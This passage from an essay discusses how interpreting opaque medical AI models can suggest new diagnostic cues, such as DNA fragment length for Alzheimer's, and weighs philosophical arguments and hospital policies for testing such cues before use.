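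The researchers also taught the surviving differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who went from guessing to doing significantly better than chance. Doctors don't need to work out a patient's sex from the retina, but the task made the study easy because every record contained the right answer. The most instructive result is that 9 of the 14 ideas failed, even though all 14 came from people looking at explanations of an accurate network and must have seemed reasonable.

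### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In a more recent example, the biotechnology company Prima Mente built a model called Pleiades that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, examined how Pleiades does this and published the results in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

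Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA, so the researchers expected the model to rely on it. They used a method that separates a model's internal numbers into distinct features, and traced which features influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine varied with the length of the DNA fragments.

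The researchers then built a logistic regression without Pleiades, using only 11 fragment-length measurements chosen from 2,478. They developed it on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from another study.

| Measurements used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
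| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

With so few people, the true figure for fragment length could be anywhere between slightly better than guessing and nearly perfect. The intervals for the three single types of measurement also overlap a lot, so fragment length may not be the best of them. The final classifier did no better than guessing on data from people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't just detect any brain disease.

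Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease. This is a serious possibility because white blood cells break open and release long pieces of DNA if a blood sample stands too long before processing. If patients' samples tended to wait longer than those of healthy volunteers, the fragments would differ for a reason unrelated to Alzheimer's. The researchers adjusted the measurements to reduce differences between batches, and a shortcut would have to be present in both studies to explain the result, but data from 25 people can't rule that out.

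The second group of people came from a separate study, but the companies did the analysis themselves, so this isn't independent confirmation. They say validation in larger groups is under way. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page nevertheless calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model. For now it is a promising hypothesis, which other laboratories can test because measuring DNA fragments doesn't require Pleiades.

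### Duede and Sullivan on opaque models

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that an opaque model does not harm science if scientists justify its findings by other means. He relies on an old distinction between how someone comes up with an idea and how they show it is right. For example, if a chemist gets an idea from a dream, others can check the chemistry without understanding the dream.

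One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. In 2021 researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot from measurements of its geometry, and attributions suggested that three of the measurements mattered most. Mathematicians used these to guess a formula. Large datasets supported the guess, but the mathematicians found counterexamples and then proved a corrected version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the network's opacity doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

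This works well for the Alzheimer's result, which blood measurements will confirm or refute. It doesn't justify using the network itself to diagnose patients, because then the network's answer would be the only justification for how each patient is treated. Someone could accept everything Duede says about discovery and still object to using an opaque model in a clinic.

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whether a model helps people understand something in the world depends mainly on the evidence linking the model to that thing, rather than on the model's complexity. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". A network that recognises melanoma can add to understanding even if it is opaque, because doctors already have plenty of evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer. A network said to detect sexual orientation from dating-site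 photographs can't, because there is no good evidence that faces and sexual orientation are connected in the way its designers suggested. People of different orientations may just choose and pose for their photographs differently.

Sullivan's view explains why a complete description of the race networks would not be enough. Researchers could learn from it exactly which pixels mattered without learning whether those pixels reflected bodies, X-ray machines or hospital routines. But her melanoma example is weaker than it looks. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited skin classifiers and found that some used the colour balance of the photograph. Evidence that moles and cancer are connected doesn't cover colour balance, so somebody has to check that the network relies on the part of the picture the evidence covers.

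Duede and Sullivan both argue that the decisive evidence comes from outside the model and that inspecting its internals is not enough. They don't settle what a hospital should do until that evidence is available.

### Three policies for an unfamiliar cue

A hospital that finds an unfamiliar cue in a model could exclude the cue, accept it if the model does well in a trial, or test it as a hypothesis before relying on it.

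Excluding the cue is the most cautious policy, and for tabular data it is often the simplest, because a designer can delete a column. Deleting the column may not work, though, since other columns can carry the same information. A model without an asthma column could still learn from inhaler prescriptions. Excluding a cue from images may be impossible. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent a network from detecting race, and instead recommend measuring how well models work for each racial group.

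Excluding a cue also does harm if the cue is real, because patients lose the benefit and nobody learns from it. This harm matters less in lending, because under the EU's new credit directive a bank can't use the hour of an application just because it might predict well.

The second policy, which London would favour, lets the hospital use the model if patients do better with it in a randomised trial, even if nobody can isolate the cue. But if the cue is a side effect of one type of scanner, the benefit may vanish when a hospital switches to another type, and nobody will know to watch for the loss.

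Researchers can test the cue first by defining it as something they can measure without the model, then looking for it where the suspected shortcut is absent. For the Alzheimer's marker, a laboratory could split each blood sample, process one half immediately and the other a day later, and see how much the delay changes the result. Other laboratories could then measure fragments from new patients without knowing who had the disease.

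Testing takes time, and how much is worthwhile depends on the harm a false cue would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that designers find 1,000 unfamiliar cues in cancer-screening models, of which 200 are real and 800 are shortcuts. Each real cue would help doctors find two more cancers a year, and each shortcut would cause them to miss one. An outside test passes 90% of the real cues and 10% of the shortcuts.

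| When hospitals start using the cues | Real cues in use | Shortcuts in use | Extra cancers found per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 200 | 800 | −400 |
| After one test | 180 | 80 | 280 |
| After two tests | 162 | 8 | 316 |

Using the cues does more harm than good until they have passed a first test. A second test helps doctors find only 36 more cancers a year. If the second test took a year and hospitals waited for it before using the cues, they would miss 280 cancers and need almost eight years to make up the loss. They would do better to start using the cues after the first test and run the second at the same time. But if each shortcut caused doctors to miss five cancers instead of one, using the cues after only the first test would mean finding 40 fewer cancers a year than without the cues, and hospitals should wait for the second test.

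The calculation assumes the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests use patients from hospitals that send every asthmatic to intensive care, a shortcut that passes the first will also pass the second, however many patients there are. The second test therefore has to differ from the first in whatever might be producing the cue, and choosing that difference takes someone who knows how the data came about.

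When people can measure a cue separately, the best of the three policies is usually to test it first, and to exclude it in the meantime if a designer can really remove it. A cue that nobody can isolate, like whatever reveals race in an X-ray, can't be tested this way yet. A hospital then has to choose between not using the model and relying on a trial that counts results separately for the groups who might be harmed.
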